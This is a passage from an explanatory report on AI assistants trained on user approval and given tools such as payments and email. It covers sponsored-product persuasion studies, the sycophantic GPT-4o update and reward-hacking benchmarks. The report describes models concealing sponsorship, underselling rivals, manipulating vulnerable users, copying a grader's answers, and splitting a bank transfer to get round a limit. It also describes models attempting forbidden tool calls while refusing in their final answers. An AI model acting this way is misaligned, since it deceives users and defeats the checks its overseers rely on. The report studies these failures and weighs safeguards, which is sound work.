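El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by facts such as age, education and income instead of biographies. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and every run of the judge after training gave a higher figure than any run before training. This is better evidence for the effect on sales messages than the original result. But election disinformation did not change on average with this audience, and Qwen produced less of it after training with the simpler method. Llama's social media disinformation fell with both audiences and both methods.

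Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They were not spending money, though, and El and Zou suggest that real customers might penalize invented details if they could check them.

The original models could already write "silicone", so training added no new action. It made the models more likely to write whatever the audience preferred, which sometimes included invented details. The same kind of training also reduced disinformation in some cases, so what an audience rewards seems to depend on the task, the model and the audience. An advertiser would have to check a model's claims separately to know whether a more persuasive model was also less honest.

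### An experiment with sponsored books

In a conversation, a system can adapt its sales message to what the customer has just said. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much this can change people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it afterwards. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

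Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
- **Chat persuasion:** the same chatbot, with an instruction to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
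- **Concealed persuasion:** the persuasive chatbot, with an instruction to hide what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
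|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from search to a neutral chatbot had no significant effect on sponsored choices. Instructing the chatbot to persuade increased them by 34.4 percentage points. The two chatbots had the same interface and listed the books in the same order, so this comparison isolates the effect of the instruction and the resulting wording more cleanly than any comparison in the feed studies. It doesn't isolate the effect of a wider action space, because the instruction gave the chatbot a new goal as well as permission to write persuasively.

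The persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books warmly and linked them to the reader's tastes. It undersold the others with short, flat descriptions or caveats. Demonstrably false praise was only about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest, so a check for false claims like El and Zou's would have missed most of the steering. Salvi and colleagues found that participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot undersold its rivals. Because the chatbot chose when to undersell, the link may partly reflect differences between conversations.

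This helps explain why labels did so little. A label identifies the sponsored book, but nothing alerts the reader to the faint praise for the other four. The 5.7-point fall from labelling was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a fall of about 15 points, so labels may have some value. Most participants in the labelled group reported no bias even after the warning. Some may have seen the labels but not considered open sponsorship a bias.

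Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but its bias harder to detect. Only 14.6 percent of participants who used the concealed version noticed any bias, about as many as with neutral placement. Accuracy in identifying promoted books, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero, averaged 9.5 percent with concealment, 17.9 percent with ordinary persuasion and 35.1 percent with labels. A company that wanted sales without complaints might well prefer the concealed version, much as a shop might keep the mild checkout design that sold more without making people angry.

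The company would not have seen the problem in satisfaction scores either. Participants rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the ordinary persuasive one, and 3.85 with search.

It is harder to judge whether the steering harmed anyone. Before they learned about the sponsorship, participants who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books at least as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But the chatbot's praise could have made people both more likely to choose a book and more inclined to value it, so the decision they made after learning about the sponsorship is the better test.

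After learning about the sponsorship, 26 people in the ordinary persuasion group switched from the book to the dollar, about one in six of those who had first kept the book. In the search group, about one in thirteen switched. Even so, 32.4 percent of the persuasion group kept their book, almost the same as the 31.8 percent in the search group. By this measure, the persuaded participants ended up no worse off on average.

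That is weak reassurance for real shops. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so steering people towards one did them little harm, whereas a real advertiser may be selling something worse or more expensive. About two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so the measure could not detect changes in how much they valued the book if that value stayed below $1. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and they shopped only once. Over repeated visits, they might have learned to distrust the chatbot or come to rely on it more.

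### Seven conflicts of interest

In the book experiment, sponsored and ordinary books were equally good on average. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested cases where the company's interest clearly diverged from the user's. They ran 23 models through simulated conversations, mostly about booking flights, with no human customers. In a prompt hidden from users, they told the model to favor certain airlines, whose flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives.

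The table lists the seven conflicts they studied and, for each, two models that behaved differently. The concealment and framing rates cover only responses that mentioned a sponsored flight.

| What the model did | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Claude 4.5 Opus, 28% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 83% |
| Mentioned a sponsored flight when the user had asked to book another | Llama 4 Maverick, 65% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 100% |
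| Described the sponsored flight more favorably | Claude 4.5 Opus, under 5% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 96% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 98% |
| Left out an unfavorable price | Claude 4.5 Opus, 0% | GPT-3.5, 92% |
| Promoted a study service after solving a math problem | GPT-5.1, 0% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 47% |
| Suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Claude 4.5 Opus, 0–1% | GPT-5 Mini, up to 100% |

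Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. No single ranking holds across all seven conflicts. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study service but often suggested the lender. A company that tested its chatbot on one conflict would learn little about how the chatbot would handle another.

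Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves. As with the books, the models could favor the sponsor through what they emphasized and omitted.

The company's request explains some of the flight results, although the prompt was worded as a suggestion. It explains less of the results for the lender and the study service, where the prompt asked for promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus still suggested the lender at least 60 percent of the time.

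Customers' apparent wealth also mattered. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. To compare the influence of users' and companies' interests, Wu and colleagues told the models each user's wealth and the commission on each flight, then fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

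Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. *α* is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. *β* measures how much the extra cost to the user lowers that tendency, and *γ* measures how much the commission raises it. For a hypothetical user with $1,000, an extra $200 is a fifth of their wealth, but for one with $100,000 it is only a five-hundredth, so a model with a large *β* would be much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the first user.

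Most models had a high baseline rate of recommending the sponsored flight. They responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate. Still, this looks more like following an instruction than maximizing revenue. Training on commissions would reward a model for finding the users and wording that brought in the most money.

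The main limit on these results is that none of the four studies tests a chatbot that has learned from real sales and then checks what happens to its customers. Wu and colleagues told models about sponsorship in a prompt and did not train them on it, and Salvi and colleagues also relied on prompts. AdLlama did learn from audience responses, as did El and Zou's models, but neither study measured whether buyers were better off.

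A prompt is at least easy to change. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead often recommended it more than 90 percent of the time, so a company would have to test such an instruction before relying on it. Companies have since released newer models, and the rates in the table may not apply to them.

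### Advertising and checkout inside chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a last resort. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version of ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 for late August.

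OpenAI's advertising system has been gaining customers and can now take more actions. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction among advertisers and places the resulting ad. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also started testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request.

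According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI clearly labels advertisements and does not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. It also assesses whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to help avoid showing advertisements to emotionally vulnerable people. Like YouTube's demotion of borderline videos, these limits restrict what the system may do, and they would apply whatever its objective was.

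If OpenAI keeps advertisements out of the answers, ChatGPT resembles the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, where sponsorship had little effect on people's choices. The 34-point gap between that chatbot and the persuasive one suggests how much advertisers might pay for OpenAI to relax the rule. Outsiders could test whether OpenAI follows the rule by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. They would also need to check how it describes rival products, because underselling the alternatives was an important part of the steering in the book experiment.

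OpenAI's published results are about what advertisers gain. WeightWatchers, for example, paid 15.3 percent less per new customer than its average through search advertising. OpenAI has also made it easier for advertisers to send it their sales records, which could help it identify advertisements that attract clicks but no buyers. Returns, complaints and unused subscriptions would be better evidence of whether buyers were satisfied.

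Chatbots are also starting to take payments. Salvi and colleagues cite the checkout that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in 2025, and shopping assistants and tools from Google, Amazon, Walmart and eBay. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that OpenAI had made its advertising link with Shopify, a provider of online shop software, available internationally.

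When a chatbot recommends a product, describes it and takes the payment, the customer may never see a page that lists the alternatives. The chatbot could then use the tricks of deceptive checkout pages in ordinary sentences, which are harder for a regulator to inspect than a pre-ticked box. If an agent buys on the user's behalf, the user may not even click to confirm the purchase. As a remedy, before asking for payment, the chatbot could show a plain price comparison written by a system that earns nothing from the sale. This would be much milder than the week's wait that British regulators imposed on payment protection insurance.

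## Assistants trained on approval and given tools, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot that recommends a product and takes the payment is usually a general-purpose model, which developers call an assistant, that also writes code, explains medical results and drafts letters. Developers do most of its training before anyone decides which tools it will have. A tool is an outside function the assistant can call, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service.

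### Training on ratings and task scores

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then to imitate good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developers score them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when choosing these signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

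Some signals are task scores, which a program computes by running the model's code against tests or comparing its answer to a math problem with the known solution. Other signals come from people's ratings. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers often train a preference model, which works like Meta's reward model for advertisements but learns from people's choices between answers instead of clicks. Both kinds of signal are proxy objectives, since tests can miss bugs and raters can prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

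A recommender usually has one job, and its owner keeps training it on what users do, so when a video service adds autoplay, the recommender soon learns from records of videos that started automatically. An assistant, however, can get a new tool without further training. At the start of a conversation, the model reads a developer's short description of what the tool does and what information it needs, then decides when to call it by generalizing from other tasks.

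This affects which kind of drift to expect. The imaginary shop's program chose the pre-ticked box because it had information showing that the box sold best. An assistant that has just received an email tool has no record of which emails earn good ratings, so it can't yet have learned to exploit them. Its early mistakes are more likely to come from unfamiliar actions, because what it learned in conversation may not carry over to sending email. If the developer later trains it on ratings or scores for tasks that use email, the optimum can shift as well.

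### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update completely four days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

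Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the developers give the thumbs score a weight of 0.3 and add it to the main score, the honest answer wins by 9.5 to 8.7. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11. The model could already flatter people, so the change comes from a rewritten metric, as with Facebook's points system of 2018, and not from a new action.

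OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial was a poor way to discover that approval was misleading, because it measured approval partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training.

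OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data. The company has since promised to hold back models that behave badly even when user trials look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

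Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of the problem in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to such treatment. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Further safety training helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can teach manipulation, but they don't measure how common it is in products, because the users were simulated.

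### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. Language models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

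Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Users typically asked for what Claude gave them, such as a verdict on whether a partner was manipulative or a complete script for a message to an ex.

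Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Type of distortion | Conversation could lead to it | Conversation has signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
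| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. Others came to believe in conspiracies against them and remained pleased with the conversation. Collecting ratings later would therefore help with regretted messages, but not with beliefs that people never discover are false.

The low ratings in the last column are less informative than they look, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign that a distortion had happened. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, if people disliked being told what to think or do, the ratings in the middle column should have been lower.

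Sharma and colleagues also tested an alternative to training on raw user ratings, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best from samples of increasing size. If the model had favored disempowering answers, they would have made up a growing share of its selections as the samples grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction. The preference model lacked the strong bias that the raw ratings suggest, but it did not make disempowering answers less common either.

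*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, argues that this weakness is general. Users notice relief, comfort and saved time immediately, so their ratings capture these benefits, but a loss of skill may take months to appear. The review cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. Immediate ratings would also miss benefits that appear slowly. For example, the review cites evidence that AI companions reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network.

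### Personal agents

The people who regretted a message had sent it themselves, but an assistant with access to their email could have sent it for them. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, and they can start these tasks without a new request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

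Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure does not measure how well the agent served them.

Approval becomes a weaker proxy when an assistant acts, because the user may not see everything needed to judge the result. A user can read all of a draft before sending it, but one who asks an agent to book a cheap flight may see only the price and the confirmation. If the agent passed over cheaper flights, whether by mistake or because an airline had paid for the recommendation, the user may never find out and may still give a thumbs-up.

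Mistakes also have more serious consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes agents that reached real systems in 2026 during tests that were meant to be simulated. Their task was the same, but their actions had real effects.

### Counting tools and checks

Wang and Huang base their proof that evaluation falls behind as an agent gets more tools on a count of quality dimensions, meaning separate ways in which the work can be good or bad. Each tool adds at least one, such as whether the agent used the calendar correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passed the right date from the calendar to the booking service. With *T* tools, the number of dimensions is at least

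*T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2

where *α* is the share of pairs that interact. Connecting a twenty-first tool takes about as much work as connecting the second, but checking how it interacts with the others means testing twenty pairs. If the budget for checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that the checks cover approaches zero.

The table assumes that every pair interacts, so *α* is 1, and that the developer can run five checks per tool. The last column comes from another example, explained below.

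| Tools | Quality dimensions | Checks | Highest possible coverage | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 210 | 100 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 1,275 | 250 | 20% | 5.1% |
| 200 | 20,100 | 1,000 | 5% | 2.1% |

The arithmetic is correct and coverage does fall quickly, but how soon it falls depends heavily on *α*. If only a tenth of the pairs interact, five checks per tool can cover the minimum number of dimensions for an agent with up to 81 tools. Nobody has measured *α* for a product like Dots, and a weather forecast probably interacts with far fewer tools than an email account does.

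Counting dimensions also treats them as equally important. With 20 tools, 90 of the 210 dimensions involve at least one of the five most dangerous tools, such as payments and email. A developer with 100 checks could cover all 90 and ten others. Coverage would still be only 48 percent, but the unchecked dimensions would carry less risk, such as how well the agent uses a weather forecast to plan a picnic. A developer could also reach 91 percent coverage and miss the one pair of tools that lets a stranger's email trigger a payment.

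Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse as coverage falls. They rely on an earlier proposition, which proves only that an agent with some unchecked dimensions does worse than the best possible agent. It does not prove that the loss grows as coverage falls, and in their own model the loss can shrink instead.

Their model adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of workers with several tasks. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions. It weights each dimension partly by how much people care about it and partly by whether a check rewards it. Suppose people care equally about every dimension, the two influences count equally, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then puts four times as much effort into a checked dimension as into an unchecked one.

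The last column of the table gives the loss as a share of the most value the agent could have produced. It rises from 1.1 percent to about 5 percent, then falls to 2.1 percent. With 200 tools, the agent neglects almost every dimension equally, so it has few checked dimensions to favor and ends up close to the even split that people want.

This example generously assumes that people's real wishes guide half of what the agent does even where nobody checks, and that the worst an agent can do is make too little effort. An agent that pays the wrong person does damage that an average over 20,100 dimensions would not capture. But the example still shows that falling coverage doesn't by itself imply growing harm. Proving that harm grows would require assumptions about which dimensions go unchecked and what an agent can do with them.

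One could also object that a single overall score might cover a whole task, since one number can depend on everything that matters. If the score always equaled the user's welfare, an agent that maximized it would have nothing to exploit. Wang and Huang reply that a single number gives an agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But the danger depends on how far the score departs from the user's welfare, which the number of dimensions doesn't measure.

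Wang and Huang propose a good experiment but did not run it. Researchers would give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the quality of its work on dimensions that the evaluation ignores. The tests described in the rest of this section don't show how that quality changes as the set of tools grows, because they either compare a fixed set of tools with no tools or vary the task while the tools stay the same.

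### Cheating on long and difficult tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through log files and speeding up a program. Every model could use a command line, run Python, and read and write files. Each task had an honest solution, but the setup also allowed shortcuts, as public tests of AI agents often do.

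In one job, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, found an index belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. The answers were correct, so a task score alone would have rewarded the shortcut.

Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, took no shortcuts on the standard jobs. OpenAI's o3 took them in 11.8 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only by reinforcement learning after its initial training on text, in 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-V3 took them in 0.6 percent. It has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but learned its later behavior mainly by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning on task scores probably explains much of the gap between the two DeepSeek models, though Thaman notes that their training also differed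 in other ways. With roughly 275 observations per model, 0.6 percent is only one or two runs, so the order of the models with the lowest rates means little.

Thaman also compared separate tasks with chains of up to seven, in which each task depended on the results of the one before. Cheating was rare on single tasks and chains of two, rose moderately up to a length of four, jumped to an average of 8.1 percent at five, and then leveled off. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1 percent is about 5 chains out of 65.

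The jump at the fifth step may come from hidden checks rather than from the length of the chain. In all four types of job, the fifth step was the first that the grader checked against hidden data, and so the first that an agent could not verify for itself. Putting a hidden check at the second step of some chains could separate the two explanations by showing whether the jump moves there.

Making the jobs harder to do honestly had a more consistent effect, increasing cheating in every model. In the difficult versions, a successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, but the shortcuts stayed the same. The cheating rate for o3 rose to 19.6 percent, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, although increases that small could be chance for any one model. Rising sales goals had a similar effect on Wells Fargo's branch employees.

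Thaman then removed some of the shortcuts. Hiding files that the agents did not need reduced cheating from 6.5 to 4.1 percent. Combining this with three other measures, including better protection for the grader, reduced it to 0.8 percent. The agents still completed 82.8 percent of their tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before. Hiding the files is close to a direct test of a smaller action space, since the models and tasks were the same but the agents could do fewer things. It interfered so little with useful work because the hidden files were useful only for cheating. Taking away an email account, by contrast, would prevent some harm but also a great deal of useful work.

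More recent models differ even more. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the two Google models are nearly 55 points apart. The models faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come mostly from the models themselves and how their developers trained them. If the rate depended only on the number of tools, it would be the same for all five. These rates can't be compared with Thaman's because the tasks were different.

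### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Tools can also expose a weakness in how developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, which they do largely in conversations where the assistant can only write. Three studies from 2026 tested whether those refusals carry over to tool calls.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums. The models received the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 correctly refused in chat, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

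The table shows how often each model broke the rules, or tried to, when it had the tool.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. According to the abstract, neither did Mistral, but the results section gives violation rates of 2 percent for claims of authority and 18 percent each for arithmetic and emergencies. Mistral therefore broke the rules no more often with the tool than without it in emergencies and on plain requests. The tool made a large difference in most of the other cases, though the comparison is not exact because Yu and colleagues had to compare a model's written advice without the tool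 to its actions with it.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. For harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, the researchers measured how often it made an unsafe tool call when given a matching request with tools. Counting only refused requests prevents a model that seldom refuses from distorting the result.

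| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often, a difference that a buyer comparing only chat refusals would have missed. Command R had the lowest rate of these failures, partly because it called a tool in response to only 11 percent of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

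The matched requests also differed in wording. The versions with tools named the tool to use, while the chat versions did not mention tools, so the more specific instruction may explain some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and that in all five a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model stop using tools altogether.

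Larger commercial models had the problem too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from around the start of 2026, mostly with requests designed to get past safety training. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80 percent of runs, and the other five models did so in 21 to 33 percent. Claude's lead came mainly from making no tool calls at all, which it did in 74 percent of runs. In runs where they did use a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

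An assistant can attempt a forbidden tool call and still refuse in its final answer. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer in 266 runs, and in 211 of those it had also attempted a forbidden call. Someone who read only the answers would have counted these runs as safe. The rate varied widely between models and was about 7 percent for Claude.

Telling GPT-5.2 to check that each action was authorized raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 31 to 73 percent, and all six models improved. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from what the tools returned. This software reduced private data in the answers of all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. The experiment could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 percentage points in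 those attempts.

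## Methods for adding a tool to an assistant

A developer has to work out which tool calls are harmful before it can block them. Suppose a developer judges an assistant by users' ratings and the share of tasks it completes. The assistant can already search the web and recommend products, and the developer now wants to let it pay for them.

In November 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, a tool that lets AI agents make purchases. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time.

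### New routes to a high score

Suppose a user wants software to edit some holiday videos, and the score is the completion rate plus the share of users who give a thumbs-up.

| Action | Tasks completed | Thumbs-up | Score | Value to the user after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a link to a suitable program | 60% | 50% | 1.10 | +$6 |
| Buy a permanent license for $15 | 90% | 70% | 1.60 | +$12 |
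| Start a free trial that renews monthly | 95% | 80% | 1.75 | −$25 |

The assistant can only send the link unless it has the payment tool. Using the tool to buy the license could double the user's benefit, but the free trial scores higher because users rate it before paying anything.

The tool also lets the assistant spend the user's money to make its task easier. It could pay for express delivery instead of looking for a nearby shop, or book the first hotel with a free room. The score rewards the completed purchase and doesn't subtract the extra cost. The assistant could also complete more purchases by describing them in a way that makes users more likely to approve.

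An assistant trained on ratings of purchases can learn that free trials score well. The developer therefore needs to look for such ways of getting high ratings before release and again after each round of training.

A developer can take each part of the score and ask how the assistant could raise it by making a payment that the user would regret. This takes little effort, but the developer will probably miss some of the ways. The developer should also ask who bears harms that the score leaves out. Some, like renewal charges, reach the user after the rating. Others stay hidden from the user, such as missing a cheaper flight that the assistant passed over. Others affect strangers, as when an assistant books tables at three restaurants and cancels two at the last minute.

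### Limits on amounts and actions

A ban on recurring payments would work better here than a spending limit of $10 per payment. The ban would block the free trial, which costs nothing on the first day, and allow the $15 license, while the limit would do the opposite. The developer can prohibit an activity without judging each use of it, as with the ban on personal calls that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss.

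Spending limits contain errors and fraud better. They need to cover total spending as well as single payments, because an assistant can split a large payment into smaller ones, as one model did in the simulated bank. With a limit of $50 per payment and $200 per month, including renewals, the user can lose at most $200 a month in payments. The payment system should enforce these limits itself, since models sometimes ignore written instructions.

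The same limits would prevent the assistant from booking most flights. Sellers impose restrictions too. Steele notes that some retailers ban AI agents, and Pogorelec (2026) warns in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that shops' fraud filters may block agents' payments. These restrictions protect sellers but could leave users with fewer shops to compare.

### Asking the user to confirm

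A fingerprint check is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but not of whether they understood it. A screen showing the items and the total lets a user catch a wrong size or an unexpected price, but it doesn't reveal a better product that the assistant left out. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) similarly distinguishes between authorizing an agent to spend and authorizing it to judge.

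Users read approval requests less carefully when the requests are frequent and nearly all of them are fine. Suppose an assistant makes 100 payments a month and two are wrong. A user who has to approve all 100 might read only one in five, and catch an average of 0.4 wrong payments. If the payment system requires approval only for the ten riskiest, the user might read nine in ten. If those ten include 80 percent of the wrong payments on average, the user would catch an average of 1.44.

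These figures are invented, and the advantage disappears if the system is bad at spotting risk. It is reasonable for the assistant to ask when, for example, the amount is large, the seller is unfamiliar, the charge recurs, or the purchase can't be refunded. Fixed rules should determine when it asks. If the assistant decided, training on completed tasks would reward it for asking less often, because users sometimes say no.

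The payment system should also write the confirmation screen. Sponsorship labels did little to counter a persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, so a warning attached to the assistant's own sales pitch may not help much either.

### No credit for influencing the user

The developer can also change what the assistant gets credit for in training, using the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues. For the payment tool, a simple version of their causal diagram has two paths:

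- The assistant's proposal → the item and its price → the user's benefit → the rating.
- The assistant's proposal → the user's beliefs → the user's approval → a completed task.

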